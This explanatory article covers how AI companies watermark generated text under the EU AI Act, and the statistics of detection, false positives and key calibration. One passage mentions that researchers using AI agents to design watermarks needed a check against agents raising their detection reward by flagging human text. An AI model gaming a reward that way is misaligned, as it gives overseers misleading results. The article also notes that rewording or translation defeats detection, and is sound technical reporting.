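These companies are watermarking text now because Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. The requirement does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter what the user supplied.

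The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, with a transition period for systems already on the market. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can comply. Anthropic, which signed it in July along with several other major AI companies, counts about 190 signatories. For text, the Code sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector found the watermark in only about 80% of psychology passages of that length.

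The law applies in the EU, but the companies have drawn the geographical line in different places:

| Company and scheme | Text with the watermark | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google, SynthID-Text | Gemini | In May 2025 Google announced a portal for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers |
| Anthropic, a version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services | Eligible organisations and some business customers, in a private preview |
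| OpenAI, textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; selected models for API customers anywhere who switch it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

Anthropic watermarks text everywhere because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists supported models as far back as Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or the rules for discarding unlikely tokens.

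OpenAI chose not to make the watermark a worldwide default at launch, saying that starting regionally lets it learn from real use. When another company's software uses the model through the API, that company decides whether to watermark the text. Whether text from the same OpenAI model has a watermark may therefore depend on where the user lives and which product they used.

### Who can check, and what a result means

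Anthropic's private preview is open to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Some companies that must check their own Claude output to comply with the Act can also join. OpenAI decides on applications case by case. Its detector reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark, and does not reveal the user, the prompt or the conversation.

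A newspaper editor could therefore apply to both companies, but a private reader with a suspicious email has nowhere to submit it. OpenAI says it keeps its detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson, who welcomed the law, as "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

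TextSeal2's operator could open part of the test to the public by publishing one of its two keys, which would let anyone run a weaker check, and keeping the other private for the full check. Anyone with the published key could also interfere with the public signal, but the operator could use the private key to expose the interference.

The companies are fairly open about what their detectors can't establish. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. The company says that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use, and that a watermark can't show how much of a passage a person wrote. Detectors can also miss the watermark if the text is short, reworded or translated by other software. Anthropic describes much the same limitations.

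A positive result does not show authorship either. Anthropic says its watermark shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation has a full watermark even though the ideas are the writer's. If Claude only corrects the grammar of an English essay, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. When a student has Claude write an essay and then replaces every word by hand, no watermark remains.

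## What happens when only one answer is valid

Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", after which a model has only one sensible next token, usually "4" but "5" in a discussion of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If a model gives "4" a probability of 1, it writes "4" with every key and with no watermark. A detector therefore can't use that token to tell whether the model used the key. The same is true of "Mathematica" after "Principia".

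Exact-match verification needs answers like these, such as the planted word "hedgehog", but they leave a text watermark nothing to work with.

The only way to watermark the sum would be to make the model get it wrong with some keys. The hard green-list rule does this, because "4" is on the red list for half of all keys. A distortion-free watermark can't. Lattimore proved that for any such watermark, even a detector that knows the model's probabilities needs at least

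T = ln(1/(4ε)) / h

tokens. Here h is the average entropy per token in natural units (0.693 times the number of bits), and ε is the highest error rate the tester accepts, both for false alarms and for missed watermarks. With ε at 1%, the minimum is 5 tokens for even choices between two words and 58 tokens for 99/1 choices. As the entropy approaches zero, the minimum grows without limit.

### How long a passage has to be

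Detectors that have only the key need much more text than this minimum. With the Gumbel watermark, a token of probability p adds H(1/p) to the score on average, where H is the harmonic number. The model writes that token with probability p, so a choice between two tokens adds an average of

p × H(1/p) + (1 − p) × H(1/(1 − p)).

Text written without the key averages 1 per token. If e is the excess over 1, then T tokens have an expected excess of eT and a standard deviation of √T, so the expected z-score is e√T. Reaching 4 takes (4/e)² tokens:

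| Each choice | Average added per token | Excess e | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.9 × 1.069 + 0.1 × 2.929 = 1.255 | 0.255 | about 250 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.99 × 1.0065 + 0.01 × 5.187 = 1.048 | 0.048 | about 6,900 |
| 100% | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | no length is enough |

At these lengths, the average watermarked passage just reaches the threshold of 4, so roughly half would still miss it. For about 95% to pass, passages with even choices need around 136 tokens instead of 64.

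Real text mixes all these kinds of choices. According to a bound in the TextSeal paper by Sander and colleagues, the Gumbel score's excess for any mixture is at least 0.645 times the entropy in natural units, or about 0.45 per bit. A text that averages b bits per token therefore needs at most about 80/b² tokens for an expected z-score of 4. At the 0.4 to 0.7 bits that Karvonen and colleagues measured in chat replies, that limit is about 160 to 500 tokens, or 120 to 375 English words, which is longer than many chatbot answers.

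A low score is also weak evidence that a text has no watermark. Lattimore's detector returns either "watermarked" or "unknown", because a watermarked text with very little entropy can look exactly like one without a watermark.

### Spike entropy

Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a related bound for green lists. It uses a quantity they call spike entropy:

S = Σᵢ pᵢ / (1 + c pᵢ), with c = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)).

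Spike entropy, which is not measured in bits, ranges from 1/(1 + c) when one token has all the probability to nearly 1 when the model spreads its probability thinly over many tokens.

The division by 1 + cpᵢ comes from the softmax, which divides every weight by the new total after the bias has boosted a green token's weight. An unlikely token barely changes that total, so it keeps almost the whole boost. A token that already had most of the probability raises the total by almost the same factor as its own weight, so its probability increases very little.

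If the spike entropy averages at least S over T tokens, the expected number of green tokens is at least

T × S × γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)).

For γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, c is 0.76 and the bound is 0.88 × S × T. The table compares it with the exact share of green tokens for the same choices as before:

| Each choice | Spike entropy | Guaranteed green share | Exact green share | Tokens for an average z-score of 4 |
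|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.724 | 63.8% | 69.0% | 110 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.627 | 55.2% | 60.9% | about 340 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.574 | 50.6% | 51.7% | about 13,800 |
| 100% | 0.568 | 50% | 50% | no length is enough |

The bound is exactly the 50% expected by chance when a token is forced, but it is too low for other choices because the proof replaces the total probability of the other green tokens with its average. In the original experiment with OPT-1.3B, spike entropy averaged 0.807. At that level, the bound guarantees an average of 142 green tokens out of 200, and the actual average was 159.5.

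### Detection rates by length and subject

OpenAI reports that textGrain's detection rate for psychology rises from about 80% at 200 tokens to 95% at 400, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Rijo quotes the company as saying that the rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", and notes that the text of the announcement gives no percentages for them. Readers would most want the figures for this subject. 樊 also names derivations of formulas as a weak spot.

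Detection rates were lower even for prose in an independent test of SynthID-Text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, used the public code with two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions with and without the watermark. The researchers set a separate threshold for each passage length, so that 1% of the unwatermarked answers would exceed it. At 200 tokens, the detector found 39% of the watermarked answers from each model. At 400 tokens, it found 59% for Gemma and 56% for Llama.

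In Meta's earlier comparison, SynthID-Text had a detection rate of 89% at the same length of 200 tokens and a stricter false-positive rate. The two tests used different models and settings, and Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest detector, which averages the g-values. A scheme's detection rate varies with the model and task.

Doubling the length raised detection rates less than expected from the formulas. If every passage had the same entropy, the z-score would grow with the square root of the length. SynthID-Text's 39% would then rise to about 71%, and textGrain's 80% to about 98%. Both fell short, probably because some passages are much more predictable than others, and their watermarks remain hard to detect even at twice the length.

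### Watermarks in code

Nemecek and colleagues also had both models write programs for 364 problems from two standard benchmarks, ten programs per problem. A watermarked program scored higher than an unwatermarked one 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, compared with 78% and 82% for prose. Guessing would give 50%.

The programs gave the detector little evidence. The researchers generated each one with and without the watermark from the same random seed, and 25% to 31% of the programs came out identical, character for character. Most were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's programs reached 200 tokens.

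Watermarking had little effect on code in this test, though many users had worried after Anthropic's announcement that it would break theirs. With the watermark, 61.8% of Gemma's programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% without it. For Llama, the share fell from 63.8% without the watermark to 60.7% with it. That drop was larger than chance would explain, and changing only the random seed caused no similar drop, but a different watermark key might have given a different result.

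Green lists can do much more damage. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) reports that a green list cut the share of passing programs from 33.8% to 15.0% on CodeLlama-7B, a Meta model for programming.

A small bias can greatly reduce how often a program works. Suppose a program has 50 positions where the right token has a probability of 99% and the alternative breaks the program. Without a watermark, the program works 61% of the time. A watermark with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 raises the average probability of the wrong token from 1% to 2.3%, and the program then works only 32% of the time.

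Anthropic says that code generally has less watermarking than other text, but that the watermark can still affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments. Anyone can delete comments without changing what the program does.

### Whether instruction tuning weakens detection

Companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot by training it further on good answers to instructions. Dathathri and colleagues suggested that training on human ratings lowers entropy. The results of Kuditipudi and colleagues seem consistent with this. Their watermark was much harder to detect in text from the instruction-tuned Alpaca-7B than in text from LLaMA-7B, the raw model Alpaca was built from.

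Their theory relates the two results through a text's watermark potential, which is 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. This is 0.28 for Alpaca and 0.59 for LLaMA. In their bounds, the length needed for detection grows with the inverse square of the watermark potential, so Alpaca would need about 4.4 times as much text as LLaMA. Since 35 tokens were typically enough for LLaMA, Alpaca would need about 155, which is more than most of its responses contain.

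But the two models did different tasks. Alpaca followed instructions, while LLaMA continued news articles, which leaves much more freedom. Le and colleagues' experiments help separate the effect of the task from that of tuning, because they used one tuned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, for two tasks. When it continued news articles, the green-list method detected 92% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. When it summarised articles, the method detected only 30%, even though the false-positive rate was probably higher. The summaries were also much shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

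Instruction tuning probably makes watermarks harder to detect, but the task seems to matter at least as much. A better test would compare outputs of the same length from a model before and after tuning, using the same prompts.

### Marking only the open choices

One remedy is to leave nearly forced tokens unwatermarked. SWEET, a method that Taehyun Lee and colleagues published in 2024, computes the entropy at each position and applies the green list only where the entropy exceeds a threshold. The detector recomputes the entropies and counts green tokens only at those positions.

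SWEET almost eliminated the damage in Le and colleagues' test on code. With it, 33.2% of programs passed, compared with 33.8% without a watermark and 15.0% with the ordinary green list.

It is less clear that SWEET made the watermark easier to detect. SWEET found 62% of the watermarked programs and the ordinary green list found 31%, but the two detectors were not equally strict. Le and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged programs that were watermarked. If the test included equal numbers of watermarked and human-written programs, the precision figures imply that SWEET wrongly flagged about 16% of the human-written ones and the ordinary green list about 4%. Much of the difference in detection could therefore come from SWEET's looser threshold.

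SWEET's detector also has to run a language model to compute the entropies, which the plain green-list test does not.

### Weighting the scores

A distortion-free watermark does little harm at forced positions, so the program can mark every token and leave the sorting to the detector. If wᵢ is the weight of token i and eᵢ its expected excess, the expected z-score is

Σ wᵢeᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²).

This is highest when the weights are proportional to the excesses. A detector doesn't know the excesses, so TextSeal bases its weights on estimates of the entropy:

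wᵢ = 0.1 + 0.9 × (hᵢ − h_min) / (h_max − h_min),

where hᵢ is the estimated entropy at position i, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest values in the passage. The most open position has a weight of 1 and the most predictable one has a weight of 0.1.

When one token in ten is an even choice and the rest are forced, these weights cut the required length to about a ninth if the entropy estimates are accurate. Perfect weights would cut it to a tenth. If every token were a 99/1 choice, all the weights would be equal and weighting wouldn't help. Weighting therefore works best when a text has a few open choices among many forced ones.

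The weights depend on the text but not on the key, so they don't favour high scores in text written without the key. They change the spread of the total score, so TextSeal computes its p-value from a Gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as that total.

The extra computation takes little time. With a compressed 0.8-billion-parameter model, detection takes 0.115 milliseconds per token instead of 0.007, or about a twentieth of a second for a 400-token answer. TextOrca, Mistral's detector, instead groups tokens by probability and gives each group its own weight. In Mistral's own test, it detected more TextSeal outputs than TextSeal's official detector.

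A detector that has only the passage can misjudge the entropy, because the entropy also depends on the prompt. When a model translates a German sentence into English, the German text may leave it almost no choice of the next word. A detector that estimates entropy from the English alone might assign substantial probability to several words and give that position a high weight. Weighting is therefore probably less effective for translations and summaries than for open-ended text.

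### Choosing among whole sentences

For translations and summaries, Le and colleagues propose SeqMark, which marks whole sentences instead of tokens. It builds on an earlier method, SemStamp, which converts each sentence into a vector representing its meaning. The key divides the vector space into green and red regions, and the model rewrites each sentence until its vector falls in a green region or the model runs out of attempts.

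SemStamp works less well for translation because good translations of a sentence all mean nearly the same thing. Le and colleagues sampled 100 good translations and found that their vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The translations therefore usually landed in the same region. If that region is red, the model must either write a worse translation or omit the watermark.

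SeqMark avoids this by comparing the candidates with each other:

1. The program samples up to 50 likely versions of the next sentence and averages their vectors.
2. It subtracts this average from each candidate's vector, leaving only what distinguishes the candidate from the others.
3. It divides the space of these differences into green and red regions.
4. It samples sentences until one lands in a green region or the attempts run out.

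After the subtraction, the average similarity of the translations fell from 0.97 to 0.01, so good translations were spread over many regions. But if only one answer is valid, all the candidates are identical, so the differences are all zero and there is still nothing to mark.

The table shows the detection rates for short outputs. The figures in brackets are the false-positive rates that the reported precision implies, again assuming equal numbers of watermarked and human-written texts:

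| Task | Ordinary green list | SWEET | SeqMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating one sentence | 37% (27%) | 30% (22%) | 77% (23%) |
| Summarising an article | 30% (5%) | 50% (45%) | 100% (23%) |
| Writing a short program | 31% (4%) | 62% (16%) | 86% (27%) |

SeqMark is clearly better for translation, but a false-positive rate of about one in four is far too high to justify accusing anyone. Such a high rate is hard to avoid when testing a single sentence, which is either green or red. If a quarter of the regions are green, a quarter of human sentences will fall in a green region by chance.

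Several sentences together give much stronger evidence. When a model translated passages of 8 to 10 sentences, SeqMark detected all of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. The ordinary green list detected 11% and SWEET 10%. Translation quality was about the same as without a watermark.

Le and colleagues attribute the improvement to entropy in whole sentences that token-level methods don't use. That can't be the full explanation, because the entropy of a sentence equals the sum of its next-token entropies, averaged over the ways the sentence could unfold. SeqMark also benefits from being able to discard a whole sentence and try again, and from having a detector with more information.

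The method's main drawback is that the detector needs the model and the original prompt to recompute the average vector, and it must reproduce the same samples exactly. A faster version trains a small network to predict the average from the prompt, but in a separate test this lowered the detection rate for single-sentence translations from 85% to 75%. The faster version still needs the prompt, so an editor who receives a translated article could not check it without the original article and the instructions given to the model.

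## How far the false-positive rate can be trusted

A detector's p-value, when computed from a formula, depends on two assumptions: the scores of different tokens are independent, and the writer's choice of words is unrelated to the key. Ordinary repetition breaks the first assumption. Anyone who can query the detector can break the second by trying different wordings and keeping those that score well.

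### Repeated phrases

A repeated phrase gets the same keyed numbers, and so the same score, each time it occurs. Suppose a person writes a 200-token list in which one combination of window and token occurs 40 times and 160 others occur once each. With γ = 0.25, a quarter of all keys make the repeated combination green. The list then has about 40 + 160 × 0.25 = 80 green tokens, compared with the 50 expected by chance. The exact binomial p-value for 80 is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 450,000, yet about one key in eight would give this list at least 80 green tokens.

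*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example in which the green-list test assigned a p-value of 10⁻²¹ to 256 tokens of unwatermarked text. The text was a short entry on a genus of insects followed by a long run of line breaks.

Earlier papers had checked false positives on only about 500 texts. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten keys each, for a million results per setting. The z-test flagged far more passages than it should have. Exact binomial and Gamma p-values reduced the excess, and counting each combination of window and token only once removed almost all of it. In the list above, the repeated combination would then add one green token instead of 40, so the expected count would be 41 green tokens out of 161, compared with 40.25 by chance.

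Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested this correction and pointed out that it can even make the detector more sensitive, because repeated phrases tend to be predictable and so carry little of the watermark. *VOW*, which also counts each combination once, reports six false positives in a million unwatermarked texts at a threshold of 10⁻⁵, where about ten would be expected.

### One key for every text

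Even with this correction, the formula only gives the false-positive rate averaged over all possible keys, whereas a provider draws one key and uses it for everything. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate for a single key can differ from this average. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag one human text in ten, the average rate is 1%, but a provider who draws one of the bad keys will flag 10% of human texts.

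*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A detector uses the key to divide the vocabulary into 100 classes and flags any text whose last token is in the first class. Any given text has only a 1% chance of being flagged under a random key. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector will flag most of what people write.

Real detectors can fail in the same way, though less severely. With a one-token window, the green list after "the" affects almost every English text. If that list happens to include many common nouns, human writing will contain too many green tokens. Counting each combination only once per text doesn't help, because the same combinations recur in other texts.

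Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several schemes, using up to 10,000 human or otherwise unwatermarked documents from each of 11 collections. They scored the first 1,000 tokens of each document and used the formula's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. They called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection, which sampling noise would cause less than once in a thousand times. The table shows the share of bad keys:

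| Scheme | Web pages (C4) | Wikipedia | Python code | Web pages on one topic (Nemotron-CC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (KGW) | 9.6% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Gumbel | 10.4% | 13.8% | 11.0% | 14.5% |
| TextSeal | 9.1% | 9.4% | 10.9% | 13.8% |
| SynthID-Text, simple average | 0% | 0% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| textGrain, reimplemented | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Averaged over keys, none of these schemes had a false-positive rate above 1.00% on any collection, so all of them would have passed a test based only on the average. OpenAI's detector is not public, so the researchers wrote their own version of textGrain from the company's technical report.

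Much of the difference between the schemes comes from the length of the window. In this experiment, the first three used one preceding token and the other two used four. When Dao and colleagues gave the Gumbel scheme a four-token window, its share of bad keys fell from 10.4% to zero on C4, and from 11.0% to 2.7% on code. Four-token phrases rarely recur across ordinary documents, but programmers copy whole licence notices and templates from one file to another. With a longer window, however, one edited word disturbs the scores of more of the tokens after it.

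The choice of key can distort comparisons between schemes too. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* reports that, for one green-list detector, the z-score that 1% of unwatermarked texts exceeded ranged from 1.75 to 2.98 depending on the key. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution, it would be 2.33 for every key.

### Calibrating on sample texts

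A provider could measure the rate of its own key instead of relying on the average. It would run the detector on n human texts and compare each new text with them:

calibrated p-value = (1 + number of sample texts that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the sample texts all contain too many green tokens, the threshold rises to match. This works for a fixed key, but only if the new texts are effectively drawn from the same collection as the sample, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

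SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector depends on calibration, because no formula gives the distribution of its scores in human text. Dao and colleagues calibrated it on 10,000 C4 web pages, separately for each of 1,000 keys, with a target of 1%. They then tested it on other collections:

| Texts tested | Average false-positive rate | Share of bad keys |
|---|---|---|
| Other C4 pages | 1.1% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 0% |
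| Patents | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% | 95.3% |
| Technical chat logs | 7.7% | 100% |
| Company emails | 10.7% | 100% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% | 100% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% | 100% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 100% |

The Bayesian detector wrongly flagged about one in three Python files, and no choice of key would have avoided this. The simple detector, which averages the same g-values, had a false-positive rate between 0.99% and 1.01% on average across all the collections after the same calibration. The problem therefore comes from the Bayesian detector's scoring and calibration, not from the watermark itself.

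Dao and colleagues think calibration amplifies a bias that the texts in a collection share. Repetition may also contribute. In human text, each scored token slightly lowers the estimated odds of a watermark on average. If the detector skips repeated windows, a repetitive program has fewer scored tokens, so the estimated odds fall less and can stay above a threshold set on ordinary web pages.

Calibration on C4 also made some other detectors worse on code. The share of bad keys rose from 11.0% to 23.8% for Gumbel and from 7.5% to 23.8% for the green list, because the correction fitted the common phrases of web pages, not those of programs. Text from a single source also changes over time. When the researchers calibrated on one year of web text and tested on later years between 2013 and 2025, the share of bad keys for these schemes grew with the number of years between the two. The Bayesian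 detector deteriorated fastest, while textGrain and the simple SynthID-Text detector hardly changed.

Calibration can work well under more favorable conditions. *DenMark* (2026), a watermark for diffusion language models, had average false-positive rates of 0.61% and 0.63% on two models at a target of 1%, and none of the 100 keys tested exceeded the target. A test of 100 keys could still miss a problem that affects up to about 3% of keys.

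These experiments do not measure the false-positive rate that Google's or Anthropic's users face. Dao and colleagues suspect that the companies use a version of the Bayesian detector, but could not confirm it. A company could calibrate separately for code, emails and other kinds of text. Google's released detector can also return "uncertain", as Nemecek and colleagues note, which a single-threshold test cannot. Still, a detector that anyone can use on any text will eventually be given a kind of writing that was missing from its calibration sample.

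### A stricter threshold

For detectors that do have a valid formula, Dao and colleagues propose a repair that needs no sample texts. The provider chooses two small numbers. One, α′, is the highest false-positive rate it will accept from its key. The other, δ, is the chance it will accept of drawing a key that exceeds this rate. The detector then flags a text only if its p-value is at most

α′ × δ.

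For an overall target of 1%, both numbers can be 0.5%. The threshold is then 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or one in 40,000.

The formula guarantees that the false-positive rate, averaged over keys, is at most 0.000025. If more than 0.5% of keys had rates above 0.5%, the average would exceed 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025. A provider therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of drawing a key with a rate above 0.5%. With any other key, a human text has at most a 0.5% chance of being flagged, so the two risks add up to at most 1%.

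Gloaguen and colleagues had suggested an equivalent adjustment while using AI agents to design new watermarks. The agents were rewarded for high detection rates, so the researchers needed an automatic check that a scheme wasn't raising its rate by flagging more human text. The Gumbel and SynthID-Text configurations they used for comparison failed the check for a fixed key.

With the stricter threshold, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys for any scheme with a valid formula, on any collection. The cost was small for most schemes when the watermarked texts were 1,000 tokens long:

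| Scheme | Detection rate at a threshold of 0.01 | Detection rate at 0.000025 |
|---|---|---|
| Green list (KGW) | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TextSeal | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Gumbel | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| SynthID-Text, simple average | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| textGrain, reimplemented | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The texts came from different models, so the table shows how much detection each scheme loses to the repair, not which scheme is best. A thousand tokens is five times the length at which detection is expected to work under the European Code of Practice, and the loss is greater in shorter passages. On the normal curve, the repair raises the threshold from a z-score of 2.33 to 4.06, so an average watermarked passage needs about three times as many tokens to reach it. The z-score of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues originally recommended is almost as strict as the repaired threshold.

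The repair can't fix the Bayesian detector. A p-value calibrated on n sample texts is never below 1/(n + 1), so reaching 0.000025 would take about 40,000 sample texts per key, and the calibration would still fail on texts unlike the sample. The guarantee also doesn't cover every kind of writing at once. A key that is good for essays may be bad for legal documents, so a provider who wants a joint guarantee for both needs an even lower threshold.

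Dao and colleagues proved that no higher threshold gives the same guarantee for every possible scheme, but the threshold may be much stricter than a particular scheme needs. Gloaguen and colleagues relaxed the best scheme designed by GPT-6 Astra until the scheme only just passed their experimental check, and found that detection of paraphrased text rose by 13 to 15 percentage points. A provider could also keep a looser threshold and test its key on large collections of text before using it. This would catch a bad key, but only for the kinds of text the provider tested.

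### From a rate to a number of people

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 10,000 human-written essays will flag about 100 of them. If it also checks 200 watermarked essays and the detector catches 80% of them, 100 of the 260 flagged essays, or 38%, will be human-written. With only 50 watermarked essays, that share would be 71%. If the university happened to use a key with a false-positive rate of 10%, it would flag about 1,000 human-written essays.

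Setting the threshold at 0.000025 lowers the expected number of wrongly flagged essays to 0.25, averaged over keys, but the guarantee for a good key is much weaker and allows up to 50. Nemecek and colleagues note that in 2024 OpenAI gave the volume of wrongly flagged text as a reason for withholding its watermark.

The risk to one person also grows with each check. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a student who hands in 40 essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false positive if the errors are independent. But the errors may be correlated. If the key happens to favour standard phrases in the student's subject, the detector could flag the same student repeatedly, and a second positive result would add little evidence.

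Testing a text against several keys similarly raises the chance of a false positive. With 100 keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, a human text has a 63% chance of matching at least one. A provider might use that many keys to trace a text to a particular user. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that the bound on false positives for such a search rises with the number of keys, and proposes a separate detection signal whose bound does not. A simpler correction is to divide the p-value threshold by the number of keys, which again makes short passages harder to detect. An editor who sends a manuscript to several companies' detectors should make the same correction.

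### Testing text as it arrives

The usual formulas for the false-positive rate assume that someone chose the length of the passage before looking at the scores. A website that monitors a stream of messages might instead test after every token and stop at the first positive result. Tested this way, even a fair coin would eventually be judged biased, because its z-score will exceed any fixed threshold at some point if the tosses continue long enough.

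*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) solves this with a method that resembles betting. The detector starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each token by a factor that averages 1 in text written without the key. For the Gumbel watermark, the factor could be twice the token's keyed number u, so u = 0.9 multiplies the stake by 1.8 and u = 0.3 multiplies it by 0.6.

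Someone betting on human text cannot expect to make money, however long they play. By Ville's inequality, the probability that their stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false-positive rate to at most 1%, the detector reports a watermark as soon as the stake reaches 100. It can stop at any time without raising the rate above that limit.

When a watermarked model chooses between two equally likely tokens, the stake in this example typically grows by 21% per token, so it reaches 100 after about 24 such choices. At a forced token it typically shrinks by 26%, so a predictable text would soon use it up. Su and colleagues therefore bet only a fraction λ of the stake on each token. One version of their factor is

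(1 − λ) + λ × (−ln(1 − u)),

which uses Aaronson's score from the Gumbel test. After each token, the detector changes λ to the value that would have worked best so far. They recommend averaging this stake with a second one, which learns the shape of the best bet from the earlier tokens.

In 500 repeated experiments with OPT-1.3B, only the betting tests kept their false-positive rate when the researchers tested continuously. Aaronson's plain sum was often somewhat better at finding watermarks in passages of fixed length, but the recommended test was roughly comparable and sometimes beat all the sums. At a low temperature, the recommended test also kept improving with length, while the sums weakened slightly as forced tokens accumulated. The guarantee assumes that the keyed numbers are independent, so continuous testing needs the correction for repetition and can still go wrong with a bad key.

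### Documents with more than one author

A positive result for a whole document does not show which part a model wrote, and the test can miss a short watermarked section in a mostly human document. With the Gumbel watermark, a passage of 100 tokens, each an even choice between two options, has an average z-score of 5. If that passage is in a 1,000-token document and a person wrote the rest, the average z-score for the whole document is 50/√1000 ≈ 1.6.

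Testing each paragraph separately finds such passages, but it also makes a false positive more likely. If an editor tests 50 human-written paragraphs at a false-positive rate of 1% each, there is a 39% chance that at least one passes the threshold.

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets an editor choose passages after seeing the scores. For any selection, it gives a minimum share of tokens that still have the watermark. All these minimums hold at once at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, so the editor can change the selection without invalidating the result.

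The method tests sets of tokens. It rules out that a set is entirely unwatermarked only if it also rules this out for every larger set that contains it. Its minimum count of watermarked tokens in a passage is the passage's length minus the number of tokens in the largest part that could still be entirely unwatermarked. A document of n tokens has 2ⁿ sets, but a mathematical shortcut makes the number of steps grow only with n².

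To gain power, the method estimates where strong signals cluster. It converts each token's score so that, without a watermark, its sign is as random as a coin toss. It then uses only the sizes of the scores to choose which positions get more weight, and keeps the signs for the test. A poor estimate of the clusters makes the minimums less informative but doesn't make them wrong.

He and colleagues tested this on a 5,454-token report about a database failure. The report combined excerpts from a published account with watermarked analyses by a Qwen model, which then lightly reworded its own sections without a watermark. The generated sections made up 38% of the tokens. After the rewording, and excluding repeated windows, 37% of all tokens still had the signal. The method detected the watermark in the report as a whole and estimated a minimum share of watermarked tokens for selected passages.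 This minimum can be far below the model's real contribution, because a token stops counting if someone changes it or any of the four tokens before it.

### Who can check the detector

An editor who receives a positive result usually has to trust the company that issued it. Anthropic and OpenAI let selected organisations use their detectors, but the companies set the thresholds themselves. Nemecek and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this is the main failure in how companies have introduced text watermarks. At that time, no company had published its detector's calibration or its error rates at the scale of real use. Published tests of SynthID-Text cover a family of methods, and the settings of the deployed versions are secret. A person whose text is wrongly flagged can dispute the result only through the company that flagged it.

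They call for five changes:

- Companies should release matching outputs with and without the watermark, and detectors should report scores.
- Companies should disclose the watermark's strength and whether they switch it off for predictable text.
- Accredited auditors should examine how companies manage keys and calibrate detectors, and people should have a way to dispute results that does not depend on the company alone.
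- Researchers and regulators should agree on a common test protocol, with results for each language and type of content.
- Companies should offer a common way to submit a text to all their detectors.

*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) recommends that a detector report its score, threshold, expected false-positive rate, supported text length and the kind of text used for calibration, rather than only a yes or no.

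Even without the key, an approved researcher could check the false-positive rate by submitting 10,000 human texts from before the watermark existed and counting the positives. A true rate of 1% would give about 100 positives, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a count of 150 would be strong evidence that the rate is higher. The researcher would need permission to run that many queries and would have to repeat the test for each kind of text and each new key.

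Publishing the key would let everyone check, but it would also let everyone write text with the watermark. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, avoid this with a digital signature, which takes a private key to create and only a public key to check. Their program works in three steps:

1. It generates a block of text in the normal way and signs a short digest of it with the private key.
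2. It converts the signature into a string of bits, with extra bits that allow for some errors.
3. It generates further short blocks, one for each bit, and resamples each block until a public function of its tokens gives the required bit.

Anyone can read the bits from the text and check the signature with the public key. A human text would pass only if it happened to contain a valid signature, which is so unlikely that false positives should never occur in practice. This low false-positive rate does not depend on common phrases or sample texts. Extra bits help where the next words are forced, so resampling can't produce a different bit.

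The scheme needs long text. If the encoded signature had 300 bits and each bit took a block of two tokens, the signature would occupy 600 tokens, in addition to the text that the program signs. A long enough stretch must also survive unchanged.

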